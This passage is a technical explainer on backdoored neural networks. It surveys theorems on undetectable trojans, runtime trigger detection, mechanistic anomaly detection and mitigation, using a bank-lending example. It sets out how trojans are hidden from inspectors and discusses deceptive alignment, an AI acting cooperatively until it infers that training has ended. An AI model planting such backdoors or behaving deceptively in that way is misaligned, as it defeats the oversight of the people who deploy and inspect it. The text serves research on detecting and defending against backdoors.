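The white-box trojans would become detectable if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a trojan that stays hidden even then. It works in deep networks, provided that they meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers to give m values, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
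- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs only within fixed limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The harm also differs from that of an ordinary trojan, which makes a network give very different answers to nearly identical inputs. Here, anyone with the key can turn any input into a very different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Suppose the bank uses a network to summarise each application as a list of numbers, and treats two applications as duplicates when their lists nearly match. The company could prepare an application that differs from a real customer's in every field but that the bank's system treats as a copy. It could also make a fraudulent application look like one from a customer the bank trusts.

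Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, when a model compresses n input values to m, the total variation distance between the honest and trojaned models is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. For a million input values compressed to 10,000, the bound is around 0.1. It covers the complete description of the model, including all its weights.

Even an inspector with unlimited time gains little, because honestly trained models contain the same weakness. An input with n values can be changed in 2^n ways by moving every value up or down by one, and the first layer maps each changed input to only m numbers. By chance, some of these changes almost cancel out and leave the output nearly the same. The inspector could list every such coincidence in the bank's model, but an honestly trained model would have them too, and the list would not show whether the company knew one of them beforehand.

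If the company is dishonest, the only trace is that matrices with more coincidences than usual turn up slightly more often. This trace is faint because, as most of the proof shows, the number of coincidences varies little from one random matrix to another.

Bogdanov and colleagues rely on the hardness of lattice problems only to show that outsiders cannot find comparable coincidences. If someone solved those problems, the trojan would remain just as well hidden, but the company would no longer be the only one able to exploit the weakness.

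The strength of the trojan measures the company's advantage as the ratio of how close together an outsider can bring the outputs of two different inputs to how close the company can bring them. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the strength is at least 2^(n/m)/√(nm), reduced by however much the later layers distort distances. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 10,000, that is 2^100/10^5, or about 10^25. A five-layer network with a standard activation function could reduce this by a factor of 10^10, to 10^15. For the random Fourier features trojan, the strength is below 1.

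A simple test nearly reaches the bound on detection. It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, and the total is slightly lower, on average, in a trojaned model. If a fair coin decides whether a model is trojaned and n is 100 times m, a normal approximation suggests that the test would be right about 51.4% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the bank would need about 2,200 independently trained models from the same company. The test's advantage over guessing is not negligible, so the trojan would not meet the 2022 definition of undetectability.

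The experiments in the paper are small. One network compressed 784-pixel photographs of clothing to 256 numbers and then processed them further. A linear classifier using its output was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Networks that meet the three conditions can therefore learn something useful. But √(256/784) is 0.57, and 2^(784/256) is only about 8, so at this size the theorem guarantees neither good concealment nor any advantage for the company. Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates for particular networks to future work.

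They also tested the strength of the trojan on single matrices. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted coincidence moved the output by 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three other search methods reached only 0.03. But a random matrix of that size would almost never contain such a close coincidence, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise the planted one. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that efficient tests might still fail, but have not proved it.

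The condition on the later layers excludes the bank's loan classifier. A network that ends in "approve" or "refuse" has to map many different applications to the same output, so its later layers cannot preserve distances. The theorem applies to networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers for other software to compare. An honest maker of such a network could also use the technique to prove ownership, by revealing a coincidence that only the maker could have known and that anyone can check with two queries.

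### If honest suppliers scramble their models too

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in networks trained by any method, provided suppliers obfuscate the networks before release. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. A supplier might have an honest reason to obfuscate a network, since weights can reveal trade secrets and some of the training data.

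The theorem uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have candidate methods for it, based on well-studied assumptions.

Obfuscation makes two programs indistinguishable only if they behave identically, and a trojaned model answers a trigger differently from an honest one. The proof therefore uses a hypothetical third program, which contains extra code that no input can activate and so behaves exactly like the honest model. Obfuscation makes these two indistinguishable. The third program differs from the trojaned model only in containing a truly random string where the trojaned model has the output of a pseudorandom generator, and no efficient test can tell these strings apart. An inspector who could distinguish the honest model from the trojaned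 one would have to break either the obfuscation or the generator.

Kalavasis and colleagues use signatures to make this trojan non-replicable too. They extend the idea to language models by further assuming that the attacker has a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text.

The condition that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models is essential, because if only dishonest companies did so, the bank could reject every obfuscated model without finding a trojan. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that white-box undetectable trojans exist for arbitrary training methods without a restriction of this kind. Current methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, so few honest suppliers could meet the condition.

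### When the attacker only poisons the data

Pichler and colleagues consider a much weaker attacker, who replaces some training examples but leaves the training itself standard. In their formal problem, the model learns from either clean or poisoned data, with equal probability. The detector receives the finished model and some fresh clean examples, and must decide which kind of data the model learned from.

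The theorem that no universal detector of poisoned data exists also applies to inspecting a finished model. Anyone with the training data can train the model themselves and then run any test that an inspector of the model could run. If they cannot detect every kind of poisoning, neither can the inspector. Collecting more clean examples does not help, because the theorem holds even when the detector is given the exact distribution of clean data.

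Pichler and colleagues also consider the best-informed detector possible, who sees the training data and knows both the clean and the poisoned distribution. His probability of error is at least

1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b),

where N is the number of training examples, γ is the share that is poisoned, and the last term is the total variation distance between a clean and a poisoned example. Each example gives him an advantage of at most γ times that distance, and over N examples these advantages can at most add up. If 0.1% of 50,000 examples are poisoned and the distance is 0.01, he is wrong at least 25% of the time.

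A distance of 0.01 means that poisoned examples look almost the same as clean ones. If every poisoned image had a coloured square that never occurs in clean images, the distance would be 1 and the formula would give no useful limit. This bound therefore matters for subtle poisoning. The theorem about universal detectors also covers conspicuous poisoning when the detector has no information about what to look for.

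The researchers stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations. They also found that almost all published defences had been tested only on trojaned models. False alarm rates on clean models were not reported, so a bank using one of these defences cannot interpret an alarm.

### What the theorems do not rule out

| Where the theorem applies | What the inspector has | Assumption needed for concealment | Inspector's advantage |
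|---|---|---|---|
| Any model whose inputs have room for a signature | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist | Negligible |
| One hidden layer of random Fourier features | All weights, training data and random numbers | Lattice problems are hard | Negligible |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights, training data and random numbers | The planted clique problem is hard | Negligible |
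| Deep networks that meet the three conditions of 2026 | All weights and unlimited computing power | None | At most about √(m/n) |
| Any network, if honest suppliers obfuscate theirs | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Negligible |
| Standard training on poisoned data, with infinitely many possible examples | The model and clean examples | None | None against the worst-case attack |

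Most networks in use fall outside the white-box rows because training changes their initially random first layer along with all the others. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether a trojan hidden in the starting weights could survive such training. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, other researchers extended this line of work to pre-trained image classifiers in 2026, under different assumptions and with some claims supported only by experiments. None of the theorems in the table shows that reading the weights is useless for an ordinary image classifier trained from start to finish. The bank may find a trojan that way, but finding nothing proves only that the model has none of the flaws the inspection can reliably detect.

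All the cryptographic definitions also need a reference distribution of honest models. A bank has one if it prescribed the training algorithm, but not if it downloaded a model of unknown origin. In that case, it has to decide what an honest maker would have done before it can ask whether the model is distinguishable from an honest one.

That decision lets the bank require suppliers to deliver readable weights and to train every layer. If a supplier delivers an obfuscated model, or one with a frozen random layer, the bank can reject it for breach of contract without having to find a trojan. These requirements don't prove that the remaining models are clean, but they exclude the kinds for which researchers have proved that inspection fails.

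The theorems show only that an attacker with the right knowledge can build a trojan that escapes inspection. Existing detectors may still catch most of the trojans that less careful attackers build. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the success of spectral signatures as evidence that trojans planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. Their paper also includes a way to suppress small triggers, even those of an undetectable trojan, by adding noise to each input. This works without knowing whether the model has a trojan.

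## Detecting a triggered input at run time

A trojan does no harm until somebody submits a trigger, and the bank sees every application before it acts on the model's answer. So even if the bank can't tell whether the model is clean, it can still try to check whether an application is a trigger. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works out when such a check can succeed. It assumes an attacker who can change the model in any way but cannot choose the trigger.

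### The game

Christiano and colleagues define a successful defense through a game between an attacker and a defender. The game starts from a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all networks with a given architecture. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws one input x* at random from that distribution. This is the trigger.
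3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses a trojaned function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, he gives the defender f and a fresh random input. On tails, he gives the defender f* and the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input. He should accept on heads and reject on tails.

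The defender has white-box access to the function he receives and knows ε. He can also draw additional ordinary inputs and see that function's outputs on them, but he never sees the other function. He would win half the time by guessing. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

In the loan example, f is the model that an honest company would have delivered, and f* is the one with the trojan.

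### Why chance has to pick the trigger

If an attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and toss a coin to decide which to call the original. The defender would be given one of the functions and the input on which they differ, but could not tell whether that function was the original.

Drawing the trigger at random does not help if the attacker sees it before he chooses f. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, each of which accepts exactly one input. Suppose the inputs are 64-bit codes and the referee draws the code x* first. The attacker picks the f that accepts x* and an f* that accepts some other random code, in effect putting the trojan in the original function and removing it from the "trojaned" one. The two functions disagree on only two of the 2^64 codes. On heads, the defender receives a function that accepts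 one random code, together with a different random code that it rejects. On tails, he receives exactly the same kind of pair, so no detector can beat a coin toss, although the VC dimension of this class is only 1.

Under the actual rules, f already accepts some code when the referee draws x*, and x* is almost certainly a different code. So f outputs no on x*, and f* must output yes. The only function in the class that does this accepts x* and nothing else. The defender can therefore reject every input on which the function outputs yes, which causes a false alarm only once in 2^64 honest inputs.

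The company that sells the "profile-cleaning" service chooses its own triggers, so the theorems about this game do not protect the bank against it. The theorems also do not protect the bank against triggers that contain a digital signature, since no random draw of ordinary applications would produce one.

### Relearning the function and voting

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best confidence he can achieve is

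max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension of the class and Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The proof gives explicit constants. Some detector has an error of at most 15dε, and against any detector, some attacker can force an error of at least (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these numbers are below one half.

The detector predicts f's output on the suspect input and rejects the input if the function it received gives a different output. It doesn't have f, but the function it received agrees with f almost everywhere. It therefore uses that function to label a sample of ordinary inputs, learns a new function from the labelled sample and uses the new function to make the prediction. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate, but is also more likely to include an input on which f and f* disagree. For this reason, the detector uses fairly small samples,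 repeats the procedure many times and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and colleagues used the same voting argument against poisoned data.

If d is 10 and ε is 0.00001, each sample contains 20,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes any input on which the two functions disagree is at most 20,000 × 0.00001, or 20%. To predict the answer, Christiano and colleagues use a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. After 20,000 correctly labelled examples, the method's error on a random new input is at most 10/20,001, or about 0.05%.

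If the defender has received f, every sample is correct and the votes are wrong 0.05% of the time on average. The majority can be wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs, since otherwise the average would be higher. If he has received f* and the trigger, a vote can be wrong because its sample was contaminated or because the prediction would have failed even with a correct sample. With 3,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more of the samples are contaminated is at most about 3 in 10 million. If fewer than a quarter are contaminated, the majority can be wrong only if the prediction itself fails in at least another quarter of the votes, which happens for at most 0.2% of triggers. The detector's error is therefore about 0.0015, the average of 0.1% and 0.2%.

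The 0.2% depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input on which the prediction usually fails. The 0.1% also matters, because a bank that receives a million honest applications could reject 1,000 of them.

The lower limit comes from an attacker who uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each and assigns the remaining probability to the last one. The attacker then picks f at random from the possible labellings and makes f* by flipping only the trigger's label. Both functions look like random labellings, so the defender can only guess when one of the rare inputs appears. For d = 10 and ε = 0.00001, this gives an error of at least 0.0045%.

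The full preprint, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), adds a detector that does no relearning. It picks a random function from the neighbourhood of the one it received and compares the two functions' answers on the suspect input. A function that disagrees with the received one on a share s of inputs gets a weight of e^(−ms), so closer neighbours are more likely to be picked. With m = 20,000 and ε = 0.00001, replacing f by f* changes the probability of picking any function by a factor of at most e^0.4, or about 1.5. A randomly picked neighbour of the trojaned function is therefore at most about 1.5 times as likely to misjudge the triggered input as one of the original.

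The guarantee for this detector is only a logarithmic factor weaker, and the defender can check the detector's quality on the specific function he has. If neighbours disagree with that function on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, then by the same argument the detector's error is at most about 0.2%, regardless of the VC dimension.

### What this means for a billion weights

Neural networks have very large VC dimensions. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest possible VC dimension, d, of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers grows roughly in proportion to W · L · log W. For a billion weights in 98 layers, their formulas give a value between 3.0 × 10^11 and 4.4 × 10^12. To guarantee an error of at most 1% for every such network, the relearning detector would need 15dε ≤ 0.01.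 With the upper figure for d, ε could be no more than 1.5 × 10^−16.

Bartlett and colleagues reach the lower figure with a network whose weights have over 300 binary digits. Real networks store weights much less precisely, which limits their VC dimension. A billion weights of 16 bits each can take at most 2^(16 billion) different settings. Labelling k inputs in every possible way requires 2^k different functions, so the VC dimension d cannot exceed 16 billion. The condition then relaxes to ε ≤ 4.2 × 10^−14, or about one input in 24 trillion. Each relearned model would need nearly 5 trillion examples.

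A trojan that reacts to a single 64-bit value is easily rare enough to meet this condition. Such rarity helps the attacker in an accuracy test, but in this game it lets the defender take larger samples without hitting a disagreement. The practical obstacle is the relearning. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. If a network learns from far fewer examples than the bounds require, the detector benefits, but its success then rests on experiment rather than the theorem.

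### When the defender's computing time is limited

The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead. "Efficient" means the algorithm finds a rule with as small an error as desired, for any distribution of inputs, with high probability and in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues prove that every class with such an algorithm is efficiently defendable if ε is below some inverse polynomial in the size of the problem. For 99% confidence, about 920 votes are enough.

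The converse fails, at least in the random-oracle model, a theoretical setting in which every program can consult the same truly random table. The counterexample is a class of 2^n functions, each with its own n-bit key. A function's output is the bit that the table lists under its key followed by the input. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because their outputs on some inputs don't help predict their outputs on others. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

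That defence is trivial because functions in this class cannot contain a trojan. Christiano and colleagues also consider functions that can override the table's answer on one chosen input. The attacker can plant a trojan in such a function, but the function's description contains the overridden input, so the defender only has to check whether the suspect input matches it. They acknowledge that this example is contrived, and conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random table. That conjecture appears to remain open.

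Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits combine AND, OR and NOT gates and can express roughly what neural networks can. Kalavasis and colleagues used similar assumptions to hide a trojan from an inspector who has only the model, whereas here the defender also has the trigger and still cannot recognise it.

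The proof uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured" at one input. The punctured key gives the right answer everywhere else, but nobody who has only that key can feasibly distinguish the answer at the missing input from a coin toss. Three programs are enough to explain the argument:

- The original program contains the full key.
- The intermediate program contains the key punctured at x*, plus the correct answer for x*.
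- The trojaned program contains the same punctured key, plus the wrong answer for x*.

All three programs are obfuscated. The original and intermediate programs behave identically on every input, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The intermediate and trojaned programs differ only in one stored bit. Anyone who could tell which program had the correct bit could also distinguish the missing answer from a coin toss, which puncturing rules out. The original and trojaned programs are therefore indistinguishable, even to someone who knows x*. This is called a hybrid argument because it compares the two programs through an intermediate one.

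With 128-bit inputs, the two functions disagree on one of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. If a million bits are enough to describe each circuit, the VC dimension is at most a million, and a defender with unlimited time would have an error of at most about 4 × 10^−32. A defender limited to polynomial time does only negligibly better than guessing. With the full key, however, the same defender could compute the correct answer for x* and see that the program's answer was wrong.

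Unlike this attacker, someone who can only poison labels cannot write the function himself. Kaneko tested this weaker attacker on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule for triggers depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the rule was an instance of learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, both stayed at chance, because planting a rule through labels requires the model to learn it, which was infeasible here.

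### Defences that read the model's mechanism

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence that involves no learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Their detector counts how many different tests the tree applied to the suspect input, and rejects the input if there were too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, each question is about one box on a form, and every combination of ticked boxes is equally likely. An input then reaches any given leaf at depth 17 or deeper with probability at most 2^−17. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so together they receive less than 1% of inputs. A detector that rejects every input that reaches depth 17 therefore raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs.

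To see why the detector catches triggers, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the trojaned tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is below 10^−10, a + b must be at least 34. Because the trigger is a random input, its depth in the original tree is at most 16 with over 99% probability. In that case, its depth in the trojaned tree is at least 18, and the detector rejects it.

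The check takes about as long as running the tree once, and the detector needs no other inputs. But the proof assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed. On real loan forms, some combinations of answers are common and others never occur, so the number of questions the tree asks no longer shows how rare an input is. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that divide inputs into regions and are constant on each, perhaps even without a uniform distribution.

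They call a defence of this kind mechanistic because it uses how the model computed its answer. Thomas Read found a counterexample to an obvious generalisation, which is to watch every gate in a Boolean formula and reject an input if any gate receives a combination of values that it almost never receives on random inputs.

Suppose a form has 30 boxes and the honest rule approves anyone who ticked the last two. The trojaned rule also approves anyone who ticked the first 29. The rules disagree only on the form with every box ticked except the last. If the trojaned rule is written plainly, one part of it checks whether the first 29 boxes are all ticked. Only one random form in 537 million makes that part true, so a detector would immediately flag a form that does.

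Read's version of the same rule checks the boxes one at a time and includes the last box in the calculation at each stage. When the last box is ticked, each intermediate result copies the most recently checked box. This happens on half of all forms, so every gate receives each combination of values on at least one form in eight. On the trigger, each gate still receives a combination that is common on other forms, and only the whole sequence is unusual. The detector might work if it first simplified the formula, but Christiano and colleagues do not give a general way to do this.

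As of October 2026, it appears to be an open question whether Boolean formulas, or equivalently shallow circuits, are efficiently defendable. If a certain problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn these formulas, so a defence would have to work without learning them.

Later work at ARC has concentrated on the more basic problem of calculating a network's average behavior from its structure. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, an ARC researcher described the conjecture that an algorithm that uses the structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives such an algorithm for simple layered networks with random weights. The problem remains open for trained networks and for networks chosen by an adversary. Solving it in those cases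 probably requires access to the training run or to the adversary's selection process, and a bank with only the finished weights has neither.

### Experiments on unusual mechanisms

Researchers have also tried to detect unusual internal processing empirically, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The defender records how a model processes trusted inputs and flags new inputs that it processes differently. The two studies described here score a detector by how often it ranks a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

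Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Detectors that compared the models' internal activations with those on trusted prompts worked on some tasks and failed on others. The best average score was 0.936 for one model and 0.791 for another. In an earlier version of the test, which used a single name for each behaviour, the detectors scored higher on most tasks, probably because they could detect the name instead of the faulty reasoning.

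*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that uses the model's loss, a measure of its error, instead of its activations. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and measures how each change affects the loss on the suspect input and on trusted inputs. If the losses rise and fall together, the model is probably using the same weights for both. On a trojan that reacts to users who are software engineers, the method scored 0.982, and the best rival scored 0.761.

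Their method also scored 1.000 on a trojan trained to hide from detectors that read activations, but that trojan was not trained to evade this method. Their mathematical explanation for its success assumes that trojans depend mainly on weights that barely affect normal behaviour. The simplest version of the argument assumes that the two sets of effects are completely separate, which they say is too strong an assumption in practice. The method also needs trusted inputs and much more computation than reading activations does. On image models, it was only slightly better than its rivals when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

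### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study trojans mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, rather than because of dishonest suppliers. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively while it detects signs that it is in training, and uncooperatively once those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative system, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that reveals the end of training. The attacker corresponds to the training process, which produces the deceptive behaviour without anyone intending it.

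The analogy gives some reason to expect ε to be small. If the deceptive and cooperative systems often behaved differently during training, further training would probably remove the deceptive behaviour. ARC therefore argues that it is reasonable to assume ε is small compared with 1/d, the condition for a successful defence with unlimited computing power.

But Christiano and colleagues consider the analogy flawed because the trigger in their game is random, whereas a deceptive system would react to an input based on its own reasoning about where it is. The relearning detector may succeed only because fresh samples are likely to miss a random trigger. If ordinary training produced a deceptive system, training a new one on its answers could produce another. Picking a random neighbour of the system avoids relearning, and they consider it somewhat more promising, but any method that favours simple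 or general functions might also favour deception.

They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a detector could recognise the internal process by which a system concludes that training is over, it would not matter whether the trigger was random. However, trained networks are already hard to understand, so they may be informally obfuscated even without cryptography. But a developer who trains a system can observe the whole training process, which might help as the full key helps against the obfuscated circuit.

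ARC proposes several variants of the game that are closer to this situation. One would let the attacker choose the trigger, if it meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching the training run.

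## Removing a trojan without finding it

A bank that cannot tell whether its model has a trojan can still try to make any trojan harmless. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, who helped design the undetectable trojans of 2022, compared this to washing hands. Nobody can see the germs, but washing removes them if they are there and does no harm if they are not.

### Further training and noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that the obvious way to remove a trojan, further training on clean data, can fail completely. They convert any ReLU network that gives yes-or-no answers into one about three times as large that gives the same answers and that gradient descent never changes. The new network contains three copies of the original and a final layer that takes a majority vote. At each step, gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error. Changing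 one weight can alter only one copy, and the other two still form a majority, so every calculated effect is zero and any trojan stays in place.

A bank that can see the weights would soon notice that training had no effect, and could start again from new random weights. The theorem shows that the bank can't count on further training to remove a trojan, not that every trojan survives it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered randomized smoothing of each application. If the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 300 to the requested amount, the share of noisy copies that the model approves can differ by at most 1.7 percentage points between requests for 20,000 and 20,013. The trojan is still in the model, but this trigger now has little effect.

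This works only if the bank knows how much the trigger changes the amount. A company that knows about the noise can build a trojan whose trigger adds 600 to the amount, and the two shares can then differ by up to 68 points. More noise would cover that trigger too, but it would also make small and large loans harder to tell apart.

A worse problem arises if the bank does not trust the model's maker. The bound on the two shares holds for any model, but it only compares two similar applications, and both answers may be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that a dishonest maker can corrupt the model's answers for every input near a chosen one. These inputs are such a small part of the population that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. In their example, a tax office buys a fraud-detection model whose maker has secretly included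 a whitelist of people whose returns always pass. These people need no trigger, and adding a little noise to their figures does not take them off the list.

### Correcting a program by asking it other questions

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues take their remedy from work of the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program should add and subtract modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the last three digits, but gives wrong results on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 700 and 450, the user picks a random number, say 123, and calls the program three times:

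1. 700 + 123 = 823
2. 450 − 123 = 327
3. 823 + 327 = 150 (modulo 1,000)

The random number cancels out, so the result is right if all three calls are. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.85³, or 61.4%, so a run fails at most 38.6% of the time. That is worse than asking directly, which fails on only 15% of inputs. But asking directly for a sum that the program gets wrong gives the same wrong answer every time, whereas these failures depend on the random number. The user can therefore repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result, without ever learning whether the program was wrong about 700 + 450. With 101 runs, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, and more runs reduce this exponentially.

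The example works because the errors are scattered. If the program failed on every sum that begins with 700, the first call would always be wrong, and repeating it would not help. An attacker would place the errors this way. To withstand this, a method must make each query, taken by itself, look like a randomly drawn ordinary input, since those are the inputs on which the bank can measure the model's accuracy.

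### What counts as clean

A mitigator is a procedure that turns a possibly trojaned model into clean predictions without deciding whether a trojan was there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' definition of a secure one starts from the true distribution of inputs and labels, D. The mitigator can query the suspect model f and draw labelled examples from D. For each D, there must be an ideal distribution of clean models that depends on D and not on f. For every f with an error of at most ε₀, two conditions must then hold:

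- The total variation distance between the mitigator's output and the ideal distribution is negligible.
- The output has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

Suppose an honest company and a dishonest one each deliver a model that passes the bank's accuracy test. After mitigation, even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell which model came from which company, so the dishonest company has had practically no influence on the cleaned model. This guarantee covers whitelists and triggers that contain digital signatures, as well as simpler trojans. The cleaned model can still make mistakes and may have adversarial examples, but the company did not get to choose them.

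A bank could satisfy the definition by discarding f and training its own model. A useful mitigator must therefore also use fewer resources than learning from scratch.

The definition requires f to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/ε₀². An accuracy test alone reveals almost nothing about triggers, but here it is all the bank needs to know about the model. The other condition is that the true labels follow a pattern of a known kind. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make their only security assumption about the labels because the attacker chooses the model and could violate any assumption about how it works, but he can't control which customers repay their loans. If the bank is wrong about the pattern, the guarantee does not hold.

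### Cleaning a whole model

The first construction is for forms made up of yes-or-no boxes. Write +1 for a ticked box and −1 for an empty one, and let +1 also stand for approval. A rule that approves anyone who ticked both of the first two boxes is then

−½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

This sum is 1 if both boxes are ticked and −1 otherwise. Any rule can be written in exactly one way as a sum of this kind, with one term for each set of boxes. The number in front of each term is its Fourier coefficient. A rule is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size, so the rule above is Fourier-heavy with τ = ½. Rules that depend on only d boxes, called juntas, are Fourier-heavy with τ = 2^(1−d), and so are decision trees that reach an answer after at most d questions.

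The mitigator first looks for the suspect model's large coefficients with Goldreich and Levin's search method, which needs only a moderate number of queries. Trying every set of boxes would be impractical for long forms, since even 30 boxes have about a billion sets. The mitigator then discards the values it found and re-estimates the coefficients of those sets from labelled examples. The cleaned model is the sum of the resulting terms.

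In the two-box example, the theorem requires that the true labels differ from the rule on at most one form in 576, and that the suspect model differ from those labels no more often. These limits keep every coefficient of the model within 1/6 of the rule's. The rule's four nonzero coefficients therefore stay at 1/3 or above in the model, and all the others stay at 1/6 or below. The search finds every coefficient of at least 1/3 and none below 1/4, so it returns the same four sets whatever the attacker did. The attacker could have influenced the result only through this list of sets.

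Suppose the form has 30 boxes and a trojan approves anyone with one particular pattern in the other 28. The pattern occurs on one form in 268 million, so the trojan changes each coefficient by less than a hundred-millionth. The cleaned model keeps no trace of the trojan, and its error is guaranteed to be below 0.7% if the bank has enough examples.

If the model were allowed an error of about τ², the attacker could remove one of the real terms, and this search could not recover it. The bank therefore needs a more accurate model as the rule becomes more complicated. With 1,024 boxes and a rule that depends on ten of them, τ is 1/512, and the model may be wrong on at most one form in 38 million. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the bank would have to test the model on 113 million labelled forms without a single error.

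The mitigator saves computing time. For rules of this kind, where the number of relevant boxes grows with the logarithm of n, it runs in time polynomial in n. The standard way to learn such a rule from examples is to estimate a coefficient for every set of up to ten boxes, and there are more than 10^23 such sets. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn these rules from random examples.

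### Cleaning one prediction at a time

The bank often needs an answer for only one loan application. A local mitigator takes that application and returns the answer a clean model would give. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct several local mitigators for models that predict a number, such as the expected loss on a loan in dollars.

Assume first that the true losses are nearly a linear function of n quantities on the form. To clean the prediction for an application x*, the mitigator picks a random ordinary application x and then a second one, x′, on the line from x* through x. It queries the model for the losses on x and x′, fits a line through the two values and computes the line's value at x*. It never has to query the model on x*, where the attacker may have planted a false answer.

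Suppose x and x′ are at distances 0.95 and 0.90 from x*, and the model predicts losses of 49 and 48. The loss falls by 1 for every 0.05 closer to x*, so the mitigator extrapolates a loss of 30 at x*. If the first prediction had been 49.1, the estimate would have been 28.2. The error grows from 0.1 to 1.8 because the two points are close together and far from x*. With n quantities, errors typically grow by a factor proportional to n.

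The mitigator must choose x′ so that it is distributed like an ordinary random input. In a ball with 100 dimensions, a random point falls within half the radius of the centre with probability 2^−100. If x* were at the centre and the mitigator chose x′ evenly along the line, half of its queries would land in that inner region, where the attacker could have corrupted every answer without any visible loss of accuracy. The mitigator therefore favours distant points, choosing the distance r from x* with a probability density proportional to r^(n−1), where n is the number of dimensions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this gives x′ exactly the required distribution, wherever x* is.

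The mitigator repeats this for many pairs, discards those that would magnify errors too much, and takes the median of the remaining results. If the true labels are within δ/(20n) of a linear function on 99% of inputs, and the suspect model is equally close to the labels, the answer is within δ of the linear function's value at x*. This holds for every x*, including one the attacker designed. With 12,800 queries, the chance of failure is less than one in 100 million, however large n is. The mitigator needs labelled examples only for the accuracy test, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

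With 100 quantities and a tolerance of 100 dollars, the model must be accurate to within 5 cents on 99% of applications. The losses must also follow a linear formula to within 5 cents for 99% of borrowers, and no lender's losses do.

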